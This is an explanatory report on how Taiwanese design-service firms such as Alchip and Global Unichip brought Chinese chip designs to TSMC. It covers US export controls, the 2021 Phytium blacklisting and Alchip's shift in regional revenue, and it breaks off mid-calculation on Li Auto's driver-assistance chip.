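# Taiwanese chip design-service firms and intermediaries in the making of Chinese AI chips at TSMC

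## What does a chip design-service firm do, and why would a Chinese designer use one to reach TSMC?

A chip design-service firm does part or all of the engineering of a chip for a client, and often orders its manufacture too. These firms exist because most companies that sell chips are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay another company, called a foundry, to make them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Turning an idea for a chip into a file that TSMC can manufacture from takes months of specialised work, and many designers lack the people to do it.

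Chinese designers of artificial intelligence (AI) chips used these firms for much the same reasons as other designers. US export controls then gave the arrangement added significance, because the foundry's customer is the design-service firm that places the order, and the company that will use the chip is one step removed. Alchip Technologies of Taipei helped the Chinese processor designer Phytium get its chips made at TSMC until the US government blacklisted Phytium in 2021. In other cases the intermediary was a front company, which places orders while concealing whom it acts for.

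### One chip, from specification to finished part

A Chinese start-up that wants an AI accelerator, a processor built for the enormous number of multiplications that AI models need, begins by specifying the chip's operations per second, memory and power. The start-up normally writes this specification itself, though it can buy help. TSMC's *Global UniChip Corp*, a profile of the Taiwanese design-service firm usually known as GUC, lists "spec-in" work among the firm's services.

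Logic design comes next. Engineers describe the circuit's behaviour at register-transfer level (RTL), using a language similar to a programming language, and simulate it until it works as intended. Software then converts the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A company with its own processor architecture usually does this step in house, because the architecture is what it sells, and it owns the resulting design.

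A design-service firm typically comes in at physical design, when its engineers decide where every gate sits on the silicon, how the wires run, and how power and the clock signal reach each corner, and check whether signals still arrive on time when the chip is hot. They need the foundry's data for this. Evertiq's *Imec selected as a TSMC Value Chain Aggregator in India*, a notice about a Belgian research institute that acts as a middleman for Indian designers, mentions transistor models, libraries of standard cells, memory compilers and ready-made circuit blocks. In a profile on TSMC's website, Alchip claims to get from final netlist to finished layout in under six weeks for a design of 20 million gates. A large AI accelerator has many times that number, so the figure doesn't show how long one would take.

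Under the usual contract, the client owns its logic and the finished layout, the design-service firm owns the circuit blocks it licensed into the chip, and TSMC owns its cell libraries and process data. The layout fits only one manufacturing process at one foundry, so a client that moves elsewhere has to pay for most of the physical design again.

The finished design then goes to the foundry for manufacture, a step called tape-out. TSMC checks the file against its design rules and makes the masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Either the start-up or the design-service firm may sign for the masks and the first wafers, and whichever signs becomes TSMC's customer.

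TSMC then makes the wafers. An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits next to the processor in the same package. Joining the two requires advanced packaging, and TSMC sells a process for this called CoWoS. Other chips go to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), which packages and tests them. Both routes require more orders, and in a full-service contract the design-service firm places all of them and owns the goods until it delivers them.

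Clients can join this chain at almost any point. Dave Hwang, who runs Alchip's North American business, said in *2026 Outlook with Dave Hwang of Alchip* (Nenni, 2026) that there is no single way of engaging with customers and that Alchip starts wherever the customer wants.

### Who signs, and what the foundry sees

However flexible the engineering, the contracts fall into three broad forms.

| Form of contract | Who signs the foundry order | What the design-service firm delivers | What the foundry sees of the end customer |
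|---|---|---|---|
| Design work only | The client, or another company of its choosing | A finished layout file | Whoever places the order; it may not learn who did the layout |
| Turnkey order | The design-service firm | Packaged and tested chips | The design-service firm, plus whatever that firm discloses about its client |
| Direct TSMC account with help | The client | Engineering and logistics inside the client's own project | The client as customer of record, with the design-service firm beside it |

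Large chip companies prefer to hold their own accounts with TSMC. AnySilicon's *Understanding TSMC's VCA Program* explains that they buy wafers from TSMC and hire several assembly and test companies (OSATs) to control price and quality, while a small designer has little reason to run a supply chain and hands all of it to a vendor. A turnkey order therefore suits a young company, but it is also the arrangement in which the foundry knows least by default. The foundry receives the complete layout in all three cases, so it can measure the chip exactly and still be wrong about whose chip it is. A customer can use a false name on a direct account as easily as on a turnkey order.

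TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* list GUC, a turnkey buyer, as the purchaser of NT$6.0 billion of goods directly and another NT$25.1 billion through TSMC's American sales subsidiary. They don't name GUC's clients, and accounting rules don't require them to. The same accounts divide revenue mainly by where customers have their headquarters, and put China at NT$327.5 billion, or 8.6% of the 2025 total. If TSMC counts GUC as the customer there too, wafers that GUC buys for a Chinese client fall under Taiwan, and the China figure excludes the turnkey channel entirely. Measuring how much Chinese work still passes through Taiwanese firms therefore requires those firms' own accounts.

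### How the money divides

A design-service firm earns two kinds of income. Non-recurring engineering (NRE) is the one-time fee for designing and preparing a chip. Turnkey revenue comes later, from buying wafers, packaging and testing, then selling the finished chips to the client at a mark-up.

A design-service firm can earn different margins on non-recurring engineering (NRE) fees and on chip sales, as an example with invented round numbers shows. Suppose the start-up pays US$30 million in NRE. The firm spends US$18 million of that on engineers, licences, masks and prototype wafers, and keeps US$12 million, or 40%. The start-up then orders 50,000 chips at US$800 each, for US$40 million. At 50 good chips per wafer, the firm needs 1,000 wafers, which it buys from the foundry at US$16,000 each, for US$16 million. It spends another US$16 million on packaging and testing and keeps US$8 million,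 or 20%. Over the whole project, it earns US$20 million on US$70 million of sales, a gross margin of 29%.

If the chip sells well and the order grows to 200,000, turnkey revenue rises to US$160 million and the profit on it to US$32 million. Total profit more than doubles, to US$44 million, while the margin drops to 23%. If the start-up had bought only design work, the firm would have booked only US$30 million in revenue, and the foundry would have billed the start-up directly for the wafers.

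GUC's real accounts follow the same pattern. According to its *2026 Annual Shareholders' Meeting Meeting Handbook* (2026), revenue grew 36% in 2025 to NT$34.1 billion, of which NT$25.7 billion came from selling goods and NT$8.4 billion from NRE. Gross margin fell from 32.4% to 24.8%, which management blamed on the larger share of turnkey work. Inventories more than tripled over the year to NT$10.1 billion, as one would expect of a company that owns its clients' chips while other companies make and package them.

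NRE income comes in lumps around tape-outs. Alchip (2026) told investors to expect strong NRE income in the second half of that year because it anticipated the tape-out of an accelerator on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. NRE is therefore an early signal for export control, since a firm that reports new NRE from Chinese clients expects to ship chips for them a year or more later. A firm that has stopped taking such NRE may still be shipping chips from earlier designs.

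### Alchip, Global Unichip and Faraday

TSMC runs formal programmes for design-service firms. It describes members of its Value Chain Alliance, which it also calls value chain aggregators (VCAs), as "independent design service companies". They can take a client through design, wafers, assembly and testing. The Design Center Alliance (DCA) covers engineering, from RTL to finished layout. TSMC counted eight aggregators and 29 design-centre partners in its 2025 annual report. A company can belong to both alliances, as GUC does.

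GUC is the closest of the three to TSMC. Its promoters signed the articles of incorporation in December 1997, its head office is in the Hsinchu Science Park, and it has more than 800 employees, according to a company brochure. TSMC is its only foundry and largest shareholder. On 23 March 2026, TSMC held 34.84% of the shares, and its representatives held four board seats, including the chair. In its accounts, TSMC valued the holding at NT$99.2 billion at the end of 2025 and classified GUC as an associate, meaning a company that TSMC influences without controlling. TSMC therefore has representatives on the board of a firm that stands between it and its end customers, but this does not show that TSMC knew who GUC's clients were in any given case.

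Engineers from Silicon Valley and Japan founded Alchip in 2003, and its shares have traded in Taiwan since 2014. It specialises in application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips for one customer or one task, and lately in AI accelerators for American cloud companies. In May 2024 it denied losing orders to smaller rivals (Taipei Times, 2024). In 2025 it failed to secure orders from its largest customer and its revenue fell 39%, to US$992 million, according to the Taipei Times, which also reported Alchip's announcement that it had won the customer back. GUC's revenue that year was roughly US$1.1 billion, so the two firms are now similar in size.

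GUC and Alchip have different ties to TSMC. TSMC's accounts list four associates at the end of 2025: the foundry Vanguard International Semiconductor, the Singapore venture SSMC, the packaging company Xintec, and GUC. Some data-aggregator pages say TSMC also owns a share of Alchip, possibly because they confuse it with GUC. Alchip's absence from the list rules out a large stake, but not one too small to give TSMC significant influence. Sources also differ on Alchip's place in TSMC's partner programmes. AnySilicon names it as an aggregator, while TSMC's website puts its profile under the Design Center Alliance. Both could be right, either at different dates or at once.

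Faraday Technology is less close to TSMC than Alchip and GUC are. It grew out of United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), TSMC's local rival, in 1993, and AnySilicon does not list it among TSMC's aggregators. It announced its first order to design AI chips for customers only in 2024. Taiwan's design-service capacity therefore extends beyond Alchip and GUC, but most of the public record on Chinese AI chips concerns those two firms.

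### Why a Chinese designer took this route

Design-service firms were openly part of TSMC's business in China long before people saw this as a loophole. In May 2011 eSilicon (2011), an American design-service company, announced that it had extended its aggregator membership with TSMC to cover Chinese customers. It already served North America, Europe and Israel.

The first thing a client bought was skill in physical design. Experienced layout engineers for the newest processes are hard to hire anywhere, and Hwang named the supply of good design staff as Alchip's own biggest problem in 2025. The engineers were often in the same country as the client. Nikkei Asia (2021) reported that nearly all of Alchip's engineering team was based in China in 2021, and the firm's profile on TSMC's website lists sales or design offices in Shanghai, Wuxi, Hefei, Beijing, Guangzhou and Jinan. But a client could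 not easily reproduce a team that had already taken many chips through TSMC's processes, with the tools and working relationship that go with that experience.

Licensed design blocks matter at least as much for AI chips. An accelerator needs a circuit that connects it to HBM and, increasingly, one that links several pieces of silicon inside a package. GUC sells both. Buyers want proof that such a block works in silicon, which can take a year or more. According to GUC's handbook, the firm taped out its HBM4 interface for TSMC's 3-nanometre process in the first quarter of 2025 and had proven silicon a year later. A 3-nanometre chip-to-chip link that it taped out in November 2023 passed validation only in the third quarter of 2025. A start-up that licenses a proven block avoids that wait and the risk that its first attempt fails.

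These firms also help small designers get attention from TSMC that they would struggle to get alone. TSMC served 534 customers in 2025, and two of them brought in 36% of its revenue. It is less clear how much a middleman helps when wafers are scarce. Johnny Shen, Alchip's chief executive, called a close partnership with TSMC vital for securing 3-nanometre capacity, but he has a commercial interest in telling clients so. I know of no public figures comparing the wafer allocations of aggregators and small direct customers.

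Advanced packaging was the newest reason to use a design-service firm. To put a processor and HBM side by side, someone has to design the interposer (the thin layer of silicon and wiring that connects them), model the heat and mechanical stress, and plan the testing. GUC offers all of this as a service built around TSMC's packaging processes. A company making its first chip lacks this experience, and a packaging mistake wastes expensive memory along with the processor.

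Most of these reasons come from the companies that sell the service, and all of them apply equally to a start-up in California. A Chinese designer's use of a Taiwanese firm is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the designer wants to hide.

### The US rules that reach an order in Taiwan

US law can govern a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for shipment to China, even if the chip never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Entity List names parties that may not receive items under US control without a licence. Foreign-made goods come under that control in two main ways.

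The first test is how much American content a product contains. Nikkei Asia reported in 2021 that the usual limit for sales to a listed Chinese company, known as the de minimis threshold, was 25%. A Taiwanese wafer contains few American parts, so little of a foundry's output exceeds the limit.

The foreign direct product rule covers far more. It can put foreign-made goods under US control if they were made with US technology, software or equipment, and an advanced foundry depends on all three. The rule also has a second condition, which differs between versions. One version depends on who the buyer is. BIS widened the rule against Huawei in May and August 2020, which cut the company off from TSMC. (Nikkei Asia described that change as lowering the content threshold to zero. The effect on suppliers was similar, but the legal instrument was the foreign direct product rule.) Another version,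 dating from October 2022, depends on what the chip can do and where it is going. A year later BIS extended this version to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese designer cannot avoid it by using an overseas subsidiary.

What the chip can do is a matter of arithmetic. The category for the most powerful data-centre chips is 3A090.a, and its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

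TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon made on an advanced process. Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

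A hypothetical accelerator that performs 200 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second has a TPP of 2 × 200 × 8 = 3,200, below the first threshold. If it uses 500 square millimetres of silicon, its density is 6.4, which still puts it in 3A090.a. Increasing the area to 600 square millimetres at the same performance lowers the density to 5.33 and moves the chip to the lower category, 3A090.b, which has its own controls.

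The foundry can measure a chip's area from the layout, but the chip's rate of calculation also depends on its clock speed and on how the logic works. The designer knows these best, though a design-service firm may know them nearly as well. A turnkey order, in which the design-service firm buys the wafers, doesn't change whether the chip needs a licence for China. But it does put another company between the foundry and the people who can vouch for the rate of calculation. This is why it matters so much which companies BIS counts as approved or authorized designers, two categories it created in January 2025.

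## How did Alchip bring Phytium's chips to TSMC, and what happened after the US blacklisting?

Phytium Technology, a company in Tianjin, designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run servers and personal computers. Alchip did the last part of the design work and supplied the chips under a turnkey order. Phytium's CPUs weren't AI accelerators, and the 3A090.a thresholds didn't exist yet. But Chinese AI start-ups were signing the same kind of contract with Alchip at the time, and nobody hid that Phytium was the customer. Johnny Shen, Alchip's chief executive, said Phytium was the first Alchip client that the US government had put on the Entity List.

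### A client with no direct line to TSMC

In *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology*, a Washington Post story reposted by the University of Colorado (2021), Nakashima and Shih (2021) traced Phytium's ownership through Chinese business records. Three state bodies set up the company in August 2014: the conglomerate China Electronic Corp., the Tianjin city government and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The supercomputing centre is a laboratory of the National University of Defense Technology, a military research institution. The US Commerce Department put both on the Entity List in 2015 for involvement in nuclear weapons activity. Many of Phytium's later shareholders also had military links.

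Phytium sold mainly to Chinese government buyers who wanted processors outside American control. Daniel Wang, Alchip's chief financial officer, told analysts in late 2020 that he expected Phytium to remain the leading supplier to that market, according to a third-party transcript, Alpha Spread's *Alchip Technologies Ltd* (2020). Shen added that Huawei, Phytium's main rival there, was more or less out of the market and that orders from Phytium had risen quite a bit as a result. US restrictions on Huawei had therefore increased Alchip's business with Phytium before the next round of restrictions hit it.

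Shen described the contract at an investor conference a few weeks before the listing. According to the transcript, Alpha Spread's *Alchip Technologies Ltd* (2021), an analyst asked whether so large a client would keep using a design-service firm. Shen replied that Phytium had no direct contact with TSMC and didn't want any. He said Phytium's general manager, mindful of "a lot of restriction", thought it better to work through Alchip than to approach TSMC himself. Shen didn't explain which restrictions. (The transcript has "Feitian", almost certainly a mishearing of Feiteng, Phytium's Chinese name.) He also said the two companies had worked together for 12 years. That is longer than Phytium had existed, so he was presumably counting earlier work with the people or institutions behind it.

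Alchip supplied engineering and licensed design blocks as well as production. Shen said a 7-nanometre design usually took 30 to 40 of its engineers and eight to 12 months. By then Alchip was refusing design-only jobs, and it owned the masks, so clients had to manufacture through Alchip too. If Alchip stopped work, Phytium could not take the masks and place its own order at TSMC, even for a chip already in mass production.

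The arrangement probably didn't keep Phytium's name from TSMC. Daniel Wang told the same conference that when Alchip asked TSMC for wafers, it had to explain which customer needed how many and for what application, and TSMC then decided how much capacity to give. He was speaking of scarce 7-nanometre wafers in general and didn't mention Phytium at that point, but Phytium was Alchip's largest client and would have been hard to leave out.

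### The Washington Post report

On 7 April 2021, the Post reported on a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), a wind-tunnel complex in Sichuan run by a major general. The US government had blacklisted CARDC in 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation. Former US officials and Western analysts told the reporters that the centre used the machine to simulate the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Engineers need to compare hundreds or thousands of shapes and flight conditions, and simulating them is far cheaper than testing each one in a wind tunnel.

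The evidence linking CARDC's supercomputer to Phytium was stronger than the evidence linking it to missiles. In papers published in 2018 and 2019, CARDC scientists named Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips as the supercomputer's processors. Those papers don't discuss hypersonic weapons, and for that link the reporters relied on their sources, many of them anonymous, and on what CARDC is known to do. Nakashima and Shih also wrote that the trade was legal.

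TSMC said it obeyed all laws and export controls and wasn't aware of any TSMC product destined for military use. Phytium didn't respond to the reporters.

### What could a signed pledge show?

Alchip's Daniel Wang told the Post that Phytium had signed an agreement stipulating that its chips were not for military use. Phytium had also told Alchip that its clients were civilians and that it made both chip series for commercial servers and personal computers. A week later, after the US listing, Nikkei Asia quoted Shen as saying that the chips were for general use and "not capable of operating under extreme conditions".

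A pledge like this gives the seller a claim against a buyer who lied, and some evidence for a regulator that the seller raised the question and acted in good faith. It can't show where the chips went. Phytium sold processors to computer makers, and its signature didn't bind them or their customers. The same CPU can run in a bank's server or a military laboratory's. Phytium also had a strong reason to sign, since refusing would have put its access to TSMC at risk. The press accounts describe the pledge without quoting it, so it's unclear whether "military use" covered running simulations at a research centre or only fitting chips into weapons.

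Shen's technical argument has the same gap. The Post's allegation was about a computer in a building, where an ordinary server chip works well. Whether a chip survives extreme conditions would matter if the allegation were that it flies inside a missile.

Alchip could have learned more without Phytium's help. The ownership records were in a public database, the CARDC papers had been published, and the supercomputing centre that co-founded Phytium was already on the Entity List. Alchip said in a 2018 news release that it had worked with "China's National Supercomputing Center", which by then had been on the list for three years. The Post did not say that this work broke any US rule. Harry Clark, a trade lawyer at the US firm Orrick, told Nikkei Asia that suppliers should in some cases hire investigators.

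However, Phytium itself was on no list, and Alchip had no legal duty to treat it as if it were. Mark Li, an analyst at the brokerage Sanford Bernstein, made the same point about TSMC, telling the Post that it could not justify to shareholders giving up legal business in its industry's biggest market. I think that is a fair defence of selling to Phytium, but it does little to defend the pledge as a safeguard, because the pledge depended entirely on the honesty of the company it was supposed to check.

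### Seven names on the Entity List

On 8 April, the day after the story, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) that it was blacklisting Phytium, the chip designers Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The department linked the seven to supercomputers used by China's military, to its military modernisation or to weapons of mass destruction programmes.

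The newspaper report probably did not prompt the government to act, though some coverage gave that impression. The docket number on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) begins with 210406, which suggests that officials had the rule in hand by 6 April. Zafar noted in *U.S. Sanctions Chinese Supercomputer Firm After Report Claimed It Supplied TSMC’s Chips* that the previous administration had already considered a similar step.

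A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides on such listings by majority vote. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than proof that a particular chip was used for a specific military purpose, and the published rule contains no evidence specific to Phytium.

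### Did the law require Alchip and TSMC to stop?

The listing required anyone sending Phytium an item subject to the EAR to get a licence, and BIS said it would presume denial. But a Taiwanese wafer rarely has enough American content to be subject to the EAR, and BIS did not extend its Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule to Phytium. On the day of the listing, Martin (2021) reported for Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Phytium could keep sourcing from TSMC.

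Both Taiwanese companies reportedly stopped or cut back their Phytium work anyway. Shen told investors on 13 April that Alchip had put all its Phytium business on hold, including production at TSMC. *US-China tech war* (Feng and Pan, 2021), a South China Morning Post article, cited one unnamed person who said that TSMC had suspended new Phytium orders but would complete those placed before the listing. TSMC declined to comment on this and said only that it would follow export restrictions. The two accounts differ on existing orders, though both could be true if TSMC finished wafers that Alchip then kept. Neither company explained what happened to those orders.

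Later that year, The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* argued that TSMC had not been obliged to stop, but did so because of how it would look to make chips that might help design weapons for use against Taiwan. TSMC never gave that reason. Republicans in Congress evidently saw the same gap in the law as it stood before October 2022. In April, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul wrote to the commerce secretary, asking that the foreign direct product rule cover every Chinese company designing chips at 14 nanometres or below at TSMC and other leading foundries.

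Alchip's legal risk went beyond the wafers, because it also supplied design services and licensed blocks, and technology of American origin remains subject to the EAR even when a foreign company transfers it. Alchip seems to have been unsure whether it needed a licence. On 13 April it said it would apply to BIS for one. A day later, according to the Taipei Times, it said it was working with US counsel to find out whether its products were subject to the rules, and would obtain a permit "if necessary".

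It is unclear whether Alchip ever filed the application or, if it did, what the result was. BIS doesn't normally publish decisions on individual licences, and Alchip mentioned neither Phytium nor a licence when it announced its third-quarter and full-year results for 2021. In an interview by 李 (2021), *美國前官員談貿易黑名單*, Mi-Yong Kim, a former Commerce official who had chaired the committee that settles disputed licence applications, reminded Taiwanese companies that a listing means they need a licence, not that they have to stop trading. But applications faced a presumption of denial, so approval was unlikely and the difference was small. Reporters at the South China Morning Post also thought BIS was unlikely to license Taiwanese chip designers, and wrote that Phytium would have to supply its server products from its stockpile of 7-nanometre chips.

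### How Taipei and Beijing responded

Wang Mei-hua, Taiwan's economy minister, said that Taiwanese companies had to obey Taiwan's rules, and that they would also pay attention to the new American rules and comply with their key criteria. According to Zafar, she also said that TSMC's business with Alchip complied with local and international regulations. The government announced no ban of its own. Ou Si-fu, a fellow at a think tank that Taiwan's defence ministry co-founded, had told the Post that Taiwan's export controls were relatively loose and that Taiwan lacked the leverage and the will to impose such bans.

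In Beijing, foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian called the listings an abuse of American power and said they would strengthen China's determination to innovate independently. Chinese state media focused on the damage in Taiwan. Global Times (2021) led with Alchip's falling shares and quoted Xiang Ligang, the head of a Beijing industry group, as saying that US pressure on mainland companies would harm the island's chip industry in the long run. It also reported that TSMC's shares had risen from NT$610 to NT$619 over the same week, and attributed the rise to TSMC's large and varied customer base.

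### The cost to Alchip in 2021

Phytium provided 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020, or about US$93 million of US$239.6 million. All Chinese clients together provided 64%, so Phytium accounted for roughly three-fifths of that share.

Investors sold at once. Alchip's shares fell 34.26% over the four sessions from 9 to 14 April, to NT$593, according to the Taipei Times. A day earlier, the newspaper had reported a 28.48% fall over the four sessions from 8 to 13 April, though the price barely moved on 8 April. Global Times counted five consecutive daily-limit falls to 15 April and wrote that the shares had lost "nearly half" their value, but five falls of 10% come to about 41%.

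Alchip told investors that losing Phytium would cut its 2021 revenue by up to 25% but that revenue would still grow by at least 20%, according to the Taipei Times. Growth of 20% would bring revenue to US$288 million. If that was the total after a 25% cut, Alchip had been expecting about US$380 million with Phytium. This fits what Daniel Wang told analysts before the blacklisting, that estimates of US$360–370 million were achievable.

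Alchip Technologies (2022) then reported record revenue of US$372 million, up 55.4%, and a record net profit of US$53 million, up 88.2%. Alchip came close to its implied forecast for a year with Phytium, although it had halted that business in the second week of April. The quarterly figures, from Alchip Technologies' *Alchip Technology Set Record Q1 Revenue, Operating Income, Net Earnings & EPS* (2021) and the company's later announcements, look less favorable for the months after the halt.

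| Quarter of 2021 | Revenue (US$ million) | Growth on the same quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First (before the listing) | 93.7 | 86% |
| Second | 97.4 | 77% |
| Third | 91.4 | 35% |
| Fourth | 89.2 | 34% |

I calculated the growth rates from the company's dollar figures because some of the percentages in its announcements don't match them. Revenue peaked in the second quarter and then slipped for the rest of the year. Alchip Technologies (2021) blamed shortages of engineers, packaging substrates and wafers for limiting third-quarter revenue, and didn't mention Phytium.

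The shortage of engineers probably also limited the damage to Alchip. Shen had said before the listing that Alchip was offered more work than it could staff, and on 13 April he said its design capacity was full, so engineers who came off Phytium projects had other work waiting. Spare wafers would have helped less, since Phytium's volume was largely on TSMC's 16-nanometre process and demand was strongest for 7 nanometres.

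At least part of the replacement revenue seems to have come from another Chinese designer. Before the blacklisting, Daniel Wang expected a data-centre CPU for Alchip's second-largest Chinese client to bring in US$50–100 million in 2021, mostly in the first half, and more than Phytium in each of the first two quarters. Alchip also had three graphics-processor projects in progress for Chinese clients, one of them for AI. After the blacklisting, Shen said the Phytium case wouldn't affect Alchip's other Chinese customers, from whom he expected rapid growth. Alchip later credited much of its record year to AI chips that entered mass production in 2021, mostly on 7-nanometre processes, but did not say how much of that revenue came from China.

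## How far have Alchip and Global Unichip left Chinese work?

Alchip depends much less on Chinese clients than it did when it lost Phytium, but it still works for them. They provided 64% of its revenue in 2020 and about 10% in 2024. Much of that fall happened because American cloud orders greatly increased its other revenue. In early 2026, when those orders were at a low point, Asia outside Japan provided nearly half of Alchip's revenue, and a chip for Chinese cars was going into volume production. Global Unichip (GUC) gets less attention for its Chinese work, although China was still its largest market in 2024.

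### Alchip's revenue by region

The table combines total revenue with the regional shares that Alchip has given investors. It has gaps for 2021 and 2022.

| Period | Total revenue (US$ million) | North America | Asia Pacific without Japan | Japan | Rest of world | Asia Pacific revenue (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 240 | – | 64% (China only) | – | – | 153 (China only) |
| 2021 | 372 | – | – | – | – | – |
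| 2022 | – | 39% | 38% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | about 950 | 63% | 22% | 6% | 9% | about 210 |
| 2024 | 1,618 | 86% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 162 |
| 2025 | 992 | 78% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 79 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 132 | 23% | 47% | 8% | 22% | 62 |

Alchip published the shares for 2022 and 2023 together. The 2024 shares come from Alchip (2025), and the 2025 split comes from the company's full-year results. The 2023 total is an estimate, calculated from the 70% growth for 2024 in Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2026). The last column multiplies each total by the share.

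The 2020 row counts only Chinese clients, while the later rows use Alchip's Asia Pacific category, which could include clients in Taiwan or Singapore. The two measures seem to give similar figures. In late 2024 Alchip estimated that 10% of that year's revenue would come from China, according to TrendForce's *Trump's Tariff Storm Spurs Taiwan's ASIC Firms to Seek Refuge* (2024), which cited the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. The Asia Pacific share that year was also 10%.

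Dave Hwang told Nenni in January 2026 that his North American unit had brought in 83% of revenue through the third quarter of 2025. That agrees with Alchip's quarterly releases, which show the North American share falling from 93% in the first quarter to 79% in the second and nearly three-quarters in the third. The share then fell to 50% in the fourth quarter, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), and Alchip reported 23% for the first quarter of 2026.

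Over those five quarters, North American revenue fell from about US$296 million a quarter to about US$30 million. Revenue from everywhere else rose from about US$22 million to about US$102 million. Asia Pacific alone brought in US$62 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with US$79 million in all of 2025.

The balance will probably swing back toward North America. Alchip told investors to expect 80% of its 2026 revenue in the second half of the year, mostly from 3-nanometre AI accelerators for North America. Each region's share of revenue in any one quarter or year therefore depends heavily on when one American customer's chips ship.

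### What moved Alchip away from China?

The US blacklisting of Phytium accounts for nearly all of the fall in the Chinese share of Alchip's revenue between 2020 and 2022. Chinese clients provided 64% of revenue in 2020, including 39% from Phytium alone. Without Phytium, the other Chinese clients would have provided 25 of the remaining 61 points, or 41%, which is close to the Asia Pacific share of 38% in 2022. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Alchip's other clients all grew at the same pace. It is doubtful that US law strictly required Alchip to drop Phytium.

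Growth in American orders explains most of the next fall in Asia Pacific's share of Alchip's revenue, from 22% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. North American revenue rose from about US$600 million to about US$1.39 billion. If Asia Pacific revenue had stayed at its 2023 level of US$210 million, its share would still have dropped to just under 13%. One customer provided 60% of Alchip's 2024 revenue, and Taipei Times reported that it was thought to be Amazon. In May 2026 Amazon paid about US$75 million for new Alchip shares.

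Commercial Times also reported that Alchip had an opportunity in America partly because Broadcom dominated cloud companies' chip projects, and some of those companies worried about relying on it too much. Chen and Chen, in *Alchip, GUC, and Faraday eye 2026 growth on US CSP chip orders*, linked the prospects of all three design-service firms to American cloud companies' push for their own chips.

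Growth in America shrinks the Chinese share of Alchip's revenue, but it doesn't by itself reduce Chinese revenue in dollars. Alchip's Asia Pacific revenue fell by more than 60% between 2023 and 2025. Part of the reason could be that Alchip is short of engineers, and a team working on an American accelerator isn't available to a Chinese client. Delays also contributed to the fall. Quartr's summary of the briefing on 2024 results lists late revenue from driver-assistance chips among the reasons Alchip expected a weaker 2025. Some older chips may also have reached the end of their sales. Any remaining decline reflects projects that export rules blocked or that Alchip chose not to take, and the published figures don't separate the two.

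The evidence for a deliberate policy is the weakest of the three. Alchip does not appear to have ever announced an exit from Chinese AI work. The closest it came publicly was in November 2024, when it said, in TrendForce's paraphrase of Commercial Times, that its Chinese revenue was relatively low and there was "no need to take unnecessary risks". According to the same report, Alchip was developing partnerships with Chinese electric vehicle makers because the car industry is generally less politically sensitive. On this account, Alchip was choosing among Chinese clients by sector.

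Quartr's summary of the briefing on 2024 results uses a stronger phrase, "strategic shift away from China". Quartr compiles its summaries from transcripts, slides and other documents, so the words may not be management's. By then Alchip earned a tenth of its revenue from China and had more American work than it could staff, so it gave up little by avoiding the riskiest Chinese orders.

There is one sign that Alchip's current Chinese business may go beyond car chips. High-performance computing made up 70% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). If Alchip counts car chips separately, they brought in at most 30%, or about US$40 million, and at least US$22 million of the quarter's Asia Pacific revenue came from something else. But if it counts powerful driver-assistance processors as high-performance computing,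 car chips could account for all the Asia Pacific revenue.

### The Li Auto "Schumacher" chip

The car business that Alchip described as less sensitive ran into US export controls almost immediately. Li Auto, a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars, was developing its own driver-assistance processor, code-named Schumacher. TrendForce's *Taiwan's Alchip Adjusts Chip Design for Chinese Automakers to Meet U.S. Standards* (21 January 2025), again citing Commercial Times, reported that Alchip had co-developed the chip, which was to be made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Tape-out was due at the end of 2024, but Alchip's application was refused because of US restrictions on exporting AI computing power to China, and the project went into redesign.

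Commercial Times relied on unnamed sources, and TrendForce carried no comment from Alchip or Li Auto and did not identify who had refused the application. BIS may have denied a licence that Alchip had openly requested, or TSMC may have used its own checks to stop a Chinese chip ordered through Alchip. Either way, the refusal is evidence that somebody examined the chip's performance before manufacture, and the Chinese customer's name doesn't seem to have been hidden.

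It may seem odd that a car part could run into limits written for data-centre chips, but the arithmetic is simple. Li Auto's finished chip, the Mach M100, delivers 1,280 trillion operations per second (TOPS), according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto's Chip Subsidiary Completes First-Round Financing of RMB 1.625 Billion* (2026). Synopsys, a supplier of chip-design software, gives the same figure. Chip companies usually count multiplications and additions separately and quote TOPS for 8-bit numbers. On that assumption, the chip's TPP is:

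TPP = 1,280 × 8 = 10,240

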